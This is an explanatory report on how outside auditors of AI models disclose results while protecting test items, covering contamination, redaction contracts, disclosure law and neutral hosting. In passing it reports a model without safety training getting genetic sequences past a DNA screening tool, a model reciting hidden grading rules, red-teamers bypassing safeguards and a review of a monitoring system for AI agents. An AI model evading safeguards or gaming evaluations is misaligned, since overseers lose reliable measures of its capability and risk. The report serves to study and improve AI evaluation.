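# Publishing AI Audit Results Without Exposing the Test: What a Third Party Can Safely Disclose

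## Why auditors publish results but keep the test secret

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation (the auditor) tests an AI model or checks claims about it made by the company that built it (the developer). The test is made up of items, each of which is a question, prompt or task, together with whatever the auditor needs to score the answer. After testing, the auditor publishes an aggregate result, a figure or grade that summarises many items, such as the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Many auditors keep the items themselves secret.

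More audit results will probably follow. In the autumn of 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised in a signed document to work with an independent outside auditor, among other voluntary steps, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### One audit from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, audited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. It had access to two unreleased versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. One of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. In SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, the model either picks every correct option from a list or writes an answer that SecureBio grades against a rubric. SecureBio ran the virology set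 at least ten times on the newer version, which scored 52.0% on average. No other model SecureBio had tested scored higher, nor did any human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only part of it.

SecureBio then published a report with that figure, the scores on its other tests, the refusal rates, and the impressions of three biologists who had spent about 22 hours talking with the model, but it kept the 322 questions private.

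AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry body MLCommons, follows the same steps on a larger scale (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Three hired suppliers wrote most of the prompts. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and collects the reply. A panel of AI models then judges whether the reply breaks a written standard, and people check a small share of those judgments. The software turns the violations into grades on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, one overall and one per hazard. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential. It drew a second set of 12,000 from the same pool for developers to practise on, and has published a tenth of those.

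The people involved in an audit want different things from the report. Developers want to know where their model fails and to have a good score to show. Businesses that build on the model want to compare it with its rivals, policymakers want results they can base rules on, and researchers want to see the individual mistakes. The owner of a dataset may want to learn how the best models perform on it without disclosing it. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, launched a blind-testing programme in July that offers this, among other things. The auditor wants readers to believe the result, but also wants the test items to stay secret enough to use on the next model.

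### Three reasons to withhold an item

The most common worry is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model that has seen an item may answer from memory, in which case its score no longer measures skill. Auditors therefore keep held-out sets, which they never publish and use only for testing. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, auditors have to send every item there, which makes even an unpublished set only semi-private.

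To prevent contamination, MLCommons keeps secret both its test questions and the exact models on its judging panel. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who had those models could use them as a filter on its own chatbot. The chatbot would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

Some test items are dangerous to publish. A good question about growing a pathogen may teach readers something about how to do it, and the correct answer certainly will. SecureBio decides what to withhold by checking material against its own list of prompts that a model should refuse, or by asking academics, civil society groups and governments. It takes the same care with transcripts, the full records of what a model received and did on an item. Its GPT-5.5 report quotes the model declining to recommend a protein design tool and then naming several suitable ones, with brackets replacing the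 purpose of the design and the names of the tools. Readers can still see from the redacted quote that a refusal can contain the answer.

Auditors also have reason to withhold attack methods, which include wordings that get a model past its safeguards and tricks that a model finds against some other system. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safety training reliably found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial DNA screening tool. The public summary calls the method known and inconvenient in practice, but names neither the method nor the tool. Publishing an attack is riskier when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. A working method for bypassing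 the safeguards on a model like that would be very useful to a criminal.

Who should see which details depends on why the auditor is withholding them, so a single rule of secrecy would work badly. Leaking an ordinary test item hurts nobody, but the item stops being a useful measure if it ends up in the next training set. Once the auditor retires it, a report can include it as an example. A dangerous item, such as a question about nerve agents, is as harmful after the test as before, because the harm comes from people reading it, though a vetted specialist can still look at it safely. The developer most needs the details of an attack method, since only the developer can fix the weakness, and the case for silence weakens once it has. If there are two reasons to withhold an item, as there can be with a virology question, the auditor should follow the stricter rule.

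### How much exposure moves a score

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked test data into a model's training data. They first trained CodeT5+, a model for program code, to spot security flaws in three public datasets. For each dataset, they then trained five more copies with a growing share of the test set mixed into the training data, from 20% up to all of it. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged functions that really had a flaw with the share of flawed functions that the model caught. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost linearly as they leaked more.

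This was unusually heavy exposure, because the copies made ten passes over the leaked items in a short final stage of training, whereas a stray web page might appear once in a huge body of other text. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with consistent findings. Leaked items help more when the model is larger or the items are repeated more often, and long training on plenty of fresh text can weaken or even reverse the effect. Models also don't memorize every public dataset. Evertz and colleagues also gave seven commercial and open models the first halves of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from one of their three datasets, and none of the models completed any of them.

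When a model correctly answers a leaked test question, it might have worked out the answer anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 coding tasks whose answers nobody could deduce. Each task offered four plausible values, and a private list invented for the experiment determined which was right. Singh trained pairs of model versions, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on every task. Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, the same as chance. With them, they gained between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained even when Singh also changed the structure around the question. This is a reason to doubt that a live test question is still secret after an auditor publishes a light paraphrase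 of it.

The most striking evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which covers 20 public benchmarks and four publicly released base models (models that have had only their main training). Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, answered it, and was allowed to keep writing. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, though neither was in their input. One output reproduced a typo from the original. An item counted as leaked only if the whole question, any options and the reference answer all matched. The table shows each model's results on two of the benchmarks, HumanEval (programming problems) and OpenBookQA (science questions), and its average over all 20.

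| Base model | HumanEval items recited | OpenBookQA items recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first of the four to last, losing 16.6 points. That is the most the recited items could have added to its score, because the recalculation assumes that ERNIE would have failed every one of them. This assumption cuts its HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66, though a model of this class can surely solve more than 4% of those problems unaided. The recalculation also misses any items that ERNIE had seen but didn't recite, so the true inflation is unknown. The experiment does establish that at least one released model contains most of several public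 test sets, including the answers.

Scoring rules leak as well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state grading rules that its instructions never gave on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with hidden grading tests. The earlier Kimi K3 appeared to do so on 1 of 63. When asked to list its instructions for one music exercise, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge counted the tasks, so the exact numbers are slightly uncertain.

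A developer can also tune a model towards a test without seeing any of its items, by practising on questions of the same kind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 coding tasks from a familiar benchmark and 62.5% on altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. But if tuning explains a good part of it, a detailed public description of a secret test carries some risk too.

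*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) offers serious counterevidence. Xiao and Cheng compared how 47 public models ranked on the original and reworded items of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Their method does detect leakage. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items showed an average gain of nearly 19 percentage points, and one of these fell 10 places on a mathematics benchmark when the items were reworded. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among public models is mostly shared, so it raises scores across the board without changing the order.

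The 47 models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, and the four base models in the table have clearly not had equal exposure. In a safety audit, a model's absolute score often matters more than its rank anyway. A regulator can't determine from rank alone whether a model can help troubleshoot a virus culture. The direction of the error also matters. Leaked safety prompts make a model look safer than it is, which is the error that could get people hurt, while leaked biology questions make it look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

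Developers have their own reasons to want tests that their models haven't seen. Google DeepMind (2026) writes that models that can "peek" at the questions get inflated scores, and that this undermines the trust of policymakers, researchers and businesses.

### What secrecy costs

When test items are hidden, outsiders can't check their quality. The answer key may contain mistakes, questions may be ambiguous, and a test with a broad name may measure something narrow. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a hypothetical "general intelligence" benchmark that mostly asks for code or recalled facts, a mismatch readers could not spot without seeing how the test works. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, study which cases the model got wrong, or confirm that it had never met the items before. Epoch AI's *Do the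 biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about biology tests. Question-and-answer benchmarks usually come with sample questions, so a reader can work out what a score corresponds to, but there is too little information to do this for the other biology tests that developers report.

This would matter less if auditors were clearly independent. Many depend on developers for access, and NPR found no common standard for what their reports include. SecureBio had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although under the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Truong and colleagues raise a commercial conflict of interest,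 since Scale AI ranks models on private tests and also sells training data to developers. None of this shows that anyone shaded a result, but it makes it harder to take auditors' results on trust.

Truong and colleagues propose to keep a test's content private and publish its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner guards the live questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests are somewhat harder to keep secret, because a developer's servers can log every word of a test, while students forget most of an exam. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance hosted by Canada's industry department, recommends that every evaluator be as transparent as possible by default and at least state the test's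 purpose and method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the result.

Auditors disclose quite different amounts about their tests. NIST plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result. MLCommons adds 1,200 sample prompts and a grade for every hazard. SecureBio reports overall statistics so that developers can't target particular tasks, but it also quotes fragments of transcripts. Every extra detail helps readers judge the score, but some details also help developers prepare for the next round, so an auditor has to decide how much it can disclose before the test stops working.

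## Agreeing before the test who may publish and who may withhold

An auditor rarely decides alone what goes into its report. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records, and the contract that grants this access usually covers publication too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers negotiate these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Readers often can't tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

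The developer and the auditor should agree on publication terms before the test, while neither knows the result. Once there is a score, the developer knows which findings it would like removed, and the auditor has weeks of work that may never be published if the talks fail.

### What the contract should settle

The contract should name an owner for every test item, because the owner decides whether it is published. The owner is usually the auditor, but different parties can supply different parts of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and the institute's experts found a way to make the model comply, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Transcripts also need an owner, since each contains both an item and the model's output. The same clause should state how long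 the developer may keep copies.

Approval of the text can mean several things. A right to comment lets the developer point out mistakes, but the auditor decides what to do about them. A right to redact lets the developer remove particular passages before publication, and a veto lets it stop the report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions. Developers often summarise outside tests in the documents they release with a new model, so the auditor also needs the right to remove anything that gives away a test item and to correct a summary that overstates the result.

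The developer's review period needs an end date. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, finished testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents on 11 August 2026 and published on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. METR ended an 11-week assessment of Anthropic on 29 October and published it a week later. OpenAI had security holes to patch, which may explain some of the difference. A sensible clause sets a number of days for review, lets the auditor publish if the developer hasn't replied by then, and allows an extension only for a weakness that attackers could still use. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix each flaw.

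The grounds for redaction should be a closed list. "Confidential information" is too broad a ground, because almost everything an auditor sees inside a company is confidential. A ground such as "details that would let a competitor copy a training method" is narrower, and a second reader can check whether a passage fits it.

Finally, the auditor should be free to tell readers that something is missing, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it. That freedom has to cover material a company leaves out as well as material it redacts. When METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks of automated AI research, it found no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic had relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

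### Terms in practice

Evaluators worked under different terms during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could use, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. The terms of the OpenAI monitoring review were stricter. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for everyone else, which OpenAI could also redact.

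Anthropic had the strongest formal rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had a narrower right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and used it heavily.

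| Work | What the developer could remove | What the auditor could tell readers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers | Non-public evidence it did not approve | Whether redacted material mattered to the conclusions | Nothing important missing, except where METR notes it |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Sensitive information | Nothing about redactions | The public got a broad summary |
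| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything | No redactions |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The amount of access probably explains more of this pattern than the contracts do. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. The other METR team spent 11 weeks with unpublished data. An auditor with deep access learns more that the developer wants to keep confidential, so a redaction clause that would remove little from a light review can remove much of a thorough one.

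OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports state what claim the test supports and which model, tools, safeguards and budget the evaluator used. Reports should also describe the tasks well enough for readers to understand what skills they test, and explain how the evaluator checked for problems such as contamination. But all of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a concern is real, nor whether readers should be told that something is missing. In the monitoring review, the evaluators could not disclose redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

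Anthropic has since loosened its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in a middle tier get similar publication rights with less access. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

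### Protecting the test, a secret or a reputation

A contract can list acceptable grounds for redaction, but someone still has to check that each redaction fits one of them. The right way to check depends on what the redaction protects.

When material is withheld to protect the test, the auditor should make the cuts itself, removing passages that would help a developer rebuild a test item or prepare for it. Auditors can also abuse this reason for withholding, for example by citing "test security" to hide an embarrassing error in the answer key. A second reviewer, independent of both the auditor and the developer, should therefore read the removed passages alongside the test items and confirm that publishing each passage would have exposed something about the test.

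A developer's secrets include its training methods, the design of its models and its plans for unreleased products. Auditors can do a lot to protect these without removing anything from the report. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename. If something must still be removed, the developer should give a reason in the published text, and a regulator or second reviewer should hold the unredacted report.

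METR has done this second reading for reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of a report on sabotage risk and concluded that, on balance, publicly stated reasons justified the redactions and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) judged the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria, including their scope. An auditor can also describe cuts to its own work without revealing much. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of it had affected the conclusions.

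No contract should let a developer remove something merely because it is embarrassing. But developers don't give reputation as the reason for a redaction, and they can also play down an embarrassing finding through careful wording, without redacting anything. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the boost that AI gave to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

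Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence fairly stated its best guess and doesn't prove that the company was protecting its image. But the sentence still left readers more confident than the private version would have. Readers learned of the difference because METR had read both versions and could publish the comparison in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

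Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk assessment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One concerned a fully redacted incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review suggested printing an abstracted version instead. A company's model is hardly an independent judge of the company, as the review acknowledged at the start, but the method is quick enough to use on every report before an outside reader sees it.

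### The evidence METR could not print

METR's November assessment is the hardest test so far of whether readers can trust a heavily redacted audit. It examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the gain. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

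The cuts limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis matters because bottlenecks determine whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

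Anthropic probably wasn't mainly hiding bad news. It was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so a finding that its own progress had doubled in speed was awkward, and METR published it anyway. The bigger problem is that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Trusting METR to report honestly is not enough, because other experts might have interpreted the same data differently. Giving a second team the same access would help with this problem in a way that stating a reason for each redaction does not.

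### When a government withholds

Governments also keep test results secret, which complicates the common suggestion of giving them the full report to check redactions. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and some categories in NIST's risk framework reportedly proved too vague to use.

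NIST never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people familiar with the matter, who told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unnamed sources. NIST would have had a good reason to withhold the wording of 139 working attacks, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attacks, the types of failure, or the flaws in NIST's framework. A summary could have included all three.

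In the autumn of 2026 the White House's cyber office also refused to release key documents about the US government's voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Publishing a framework's rules and procedures gives away much less than publishing test items. Without those rules and procedures, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through government testing.

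A regulator's copy is a weak safeguard if nobody oversees the regulator. The auditor should also keep a full copy, and the contract should let a second reviewer outside government read it.

### What the law lets a company remove

The table compares four sets of rules on what companies may leave out of the documents they publish. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such, but it is the only one of the four that requires companies to publish an outside auditor's report.

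| Rule | What the company publishes | Grounds for removal | Who gets the full version | Explanation of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The developer keeps it for five years | In the public version, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow |
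| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Anything that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, with exceptions for national security law | No specific duty to explain them to readers |
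| Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Risk assessments and independent audit reports, within three months of receiving the audit | Confidential information, significant security vulnerabilities, public security, harm to users | The European Commission and the national regulator | To the regulators, with the full report |

Under California law, readers get an explanation of what was cut, but the developer keeps the full text, so nobody routinely compares the two versions. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators receive both the full text and the reasons for the cuts, but readers have no right to the reasons. A private contract can require both a public reason for every cut and a complete copy held by someone other than the developer.

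None of the four rules lists the secrecy of an auditor's test as a separate ground for withholding information. A dangerous biology question would probably fall under public safety in California, but an ordinary held-out item is neither dangerous nor the developer's trade secret, so the auditor has to protect it by contract. The European code makes this more pressing, because developers who sign it must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the test belongs to an outside auditor, the contract should let the auditor send those samples directly to the AI Office, so that the developer doesn't need to assemble them. Under the code, developers should also attach outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality permits, and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Of the four rules, this provision comes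 closest to giving AI auditors a right to publish.

### The developer's veto

Developers have real reasons to want the final say over what an auditor publishes. An auditor may publish a harmless-looking number without realising that it reveals the size of a training run, and the disclosure can't be undone. A report may describe a security hole before the developer has closed it. Reuters reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Most access is still voluntary, so a developer that fears losing control of its secrets can refuse to let the auditor in, and then the public gets no audit results.

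But a developer veto lets publication depend on the result. Suppose auditors complete ten audits, four of which find serious problems, and developers block three of those four. Readers then see seven reports, only one of them bad, so the rate of serious problems looks like 14% when it is 40%. Even an unused veto does some damage, because readers can't know how many reports are missing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a broader case against opaque judgments. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Researchers can't develop safety standards at this stage if they have to take evaluators' opinions on trust. This applies most strongly to risks that people don't yet know how to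 measure. For a well-understood test such as the SAT, a trusted verdict with little supporting detail may be enough.

Publication does not seem to put much pressure on developers even now. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the true share of ignored findings could be much lower. But outsiders can at least ask about a published finding, and a veto on publication would take away that chance.

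The case for secrecy supports redaction and delay much better than it supports a veto. The developer can have the particular passages that contain trade secrets removed, and a security hole has to stay secret only until someone fixes it. A verdict such as "the safeguards failed" seldom reveals either. The case is harder when the same fact is both a valuable secret and the main evidence of risk, as it was in METR's assessment. The auditor should then still publish its conclusion, state that evidence has been left out, and let a second reviewer examine that evidence. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this but don't include a second reviewer. SecureBio has no such protection for its current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights after the review.

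## Running the test without handing it to the developer

The developer can learn what is in a test while the auditor is running it, and the contracts and careful editing that control what the public learns don't prevent this. The strongest commercial models run only on computers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company that resells access, and the auditor has to send every test item there as readable text. The developer can therefore have the whole test before the auditor starts writing its report.

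The developer doesn't get the answer key but may not need it. Its own experts can answer many of the questions, and the right response to a prompt asking for help with a crime is obviously to refuse.

A company that stores the requests it receives could train on an auditor's test by accident, because an engineer who later gathers stored text for training may not know that some of it came from an auditor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that even contracts and systems designed to keep no logs might not prevent this.

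### Who has to trust whom

An auditor can run a test on a closed model in five main ways, which differ in who could misuse the test items and who could misuse the model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

| Arrangement | Who could read the items | What the auditor must trust | What the developer must trust |
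|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through the developer's servers | The developer | The developer's goodwill and its handling of stored data | Almost nothing |
| The same, with a promise not to retain data | The developer, while the test runs | That the developer keeps the promise and its systems work as described | That the auditor won't misuse a model whose use leaves no record |
| The auditor holds the model | Only the auditor | Its own security | The auditor's honesty and security, with the weights at stake |
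| A neutral host runs both | The host | The host | The host |
| A secure enclave runs both | Only the auditor, if everything works | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside | The same |

The auditor is safest if it holds the model. The next safest options are, in order, the enclave, the neutral host, the promise and ordinary access. The developer would rank them almost in reverse. But both sides should prefer a working enclave to a neutral host, because the host's staff could read both the test and the model.

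If the developer has published the model's weights, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the auditor can download them and run the test on its own machines. Developers of closed models are much less willing to hand over a copy, because the weights are the product of most of their spending. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for work that requires it, such as studying a model's internal activity. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

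### ARC Prize and the promise not to keep data

Most auditors of closed models therefore have to rely on some kind of promise. The nonprofit ARC Prize has been unusually open about its arrangements. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which a model must work out an unfamiliar rule, either from examples on a grid or by playing a small game.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. A few trusted parties can access the private set, which ARC uses to rank entries in its competition. ARC sends the semi-private set to companies' servers to test leading models. Every provider must agree not to retain any of this data, and ARC also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. ARC normally turns off web search, because a model's searches could leak a task to the web.

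ARC also relies on incentives. It requires commercial providers to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company earning that much from customers needs a model that does well on more than one benchmark.

ARC still acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It releases a new version of the test about once a year and tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models may have practised on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap can suggest that the semi-private ones are leaking as well. This sign becomes less reliable as models improve. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. A model with that score on the semi-private tasks can do at most 1.5 points better on the public ones, whether or not anything has leaked.

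Anthropic changed its retention policy on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic will keep all prompts and replies for its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had a no-retention arrangement. ARC declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose the hidden tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. ARC said it would post results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

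Anthropic had a good reason for the rule, which was to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests, not to collect training data. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a harmful prompt in the hope that one gets through, and Anthropic's software needs to look at the requests together to spot this. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance when the software flags possible harm, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires a longer period.

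ARC's coloured grids are unlikely to set off a filter for dangerous content, but a safety auditor's test consists largely of prompts that such a filter is built to catch. Those prompts are the most likely to be read by a human reviewer and kept after the 30 days. Going through a reseller doesn't help much, because the rule also covers access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. With Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the stored data stays with Amazon or Google.

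ARC eventually tested Fable 5. Its results list now shows scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't show when ARC ran the tests or what retention terms applied. ARC's policy still requires every provider to retain no data, so Anthropic may have made an exception, though its published rule doesn't mention one for evaluators. The next big release, Claude Opus 5, caused less trouble. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists "no data retention" among the model's features, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores on all three versions of the test.

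Nobody involved seems to have broken a promise. The standard terms changed on the day of a major release, and ARC had to choose between keeping its test secret and publishing a timely score. An auditor can reduce this risk by getting written terms for the particular model before testing starts. The terms should cover resellers, backups, and what happens to prompts that a safety filter flags. Even then, the auditor can't inspect the developer's systems to check that it deleted the prompts.

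### A neutral host

A third organisation can run the model and the test on its own computers, so that the developer doesn't have to share the model with the test's owner and the owner doesn't have to share the test with the developer. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the agency's blind-testing programme, in which dataset owners submit test data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed-off environment. NIST promises to protect the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", the US government's category for sensitive but not classified material. The results go on a public website, but the test data stays hidden.

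A hospital could use such a host to test several models on its records without sending the records to several companies. Developers can compare their models with others on the same data and metrics, with less worry that a rival trained on the answers.

AITE is still small. Its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, and NIST will accept only a very limited number of outside tests and models in the opening phase. NIST also warns that a score on these tasks doesn't predict performance on new ones. Developers of the most capable closed models would have to be willing to place them with a government agency. If the host instead sent the test items to a developer's servers, the developer could see them.

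Both sides also have to trust the host to publish the results as well as maintain security. NIST never published the report on its 2024 exercise in attacking AI systems, so an agency can guard a test well and still be an unreliable publisher. AITE's commitment to public results helps, but an auditor should have its own right to publish the score, whichever host it uses.

### How an enclave keeps its operator out

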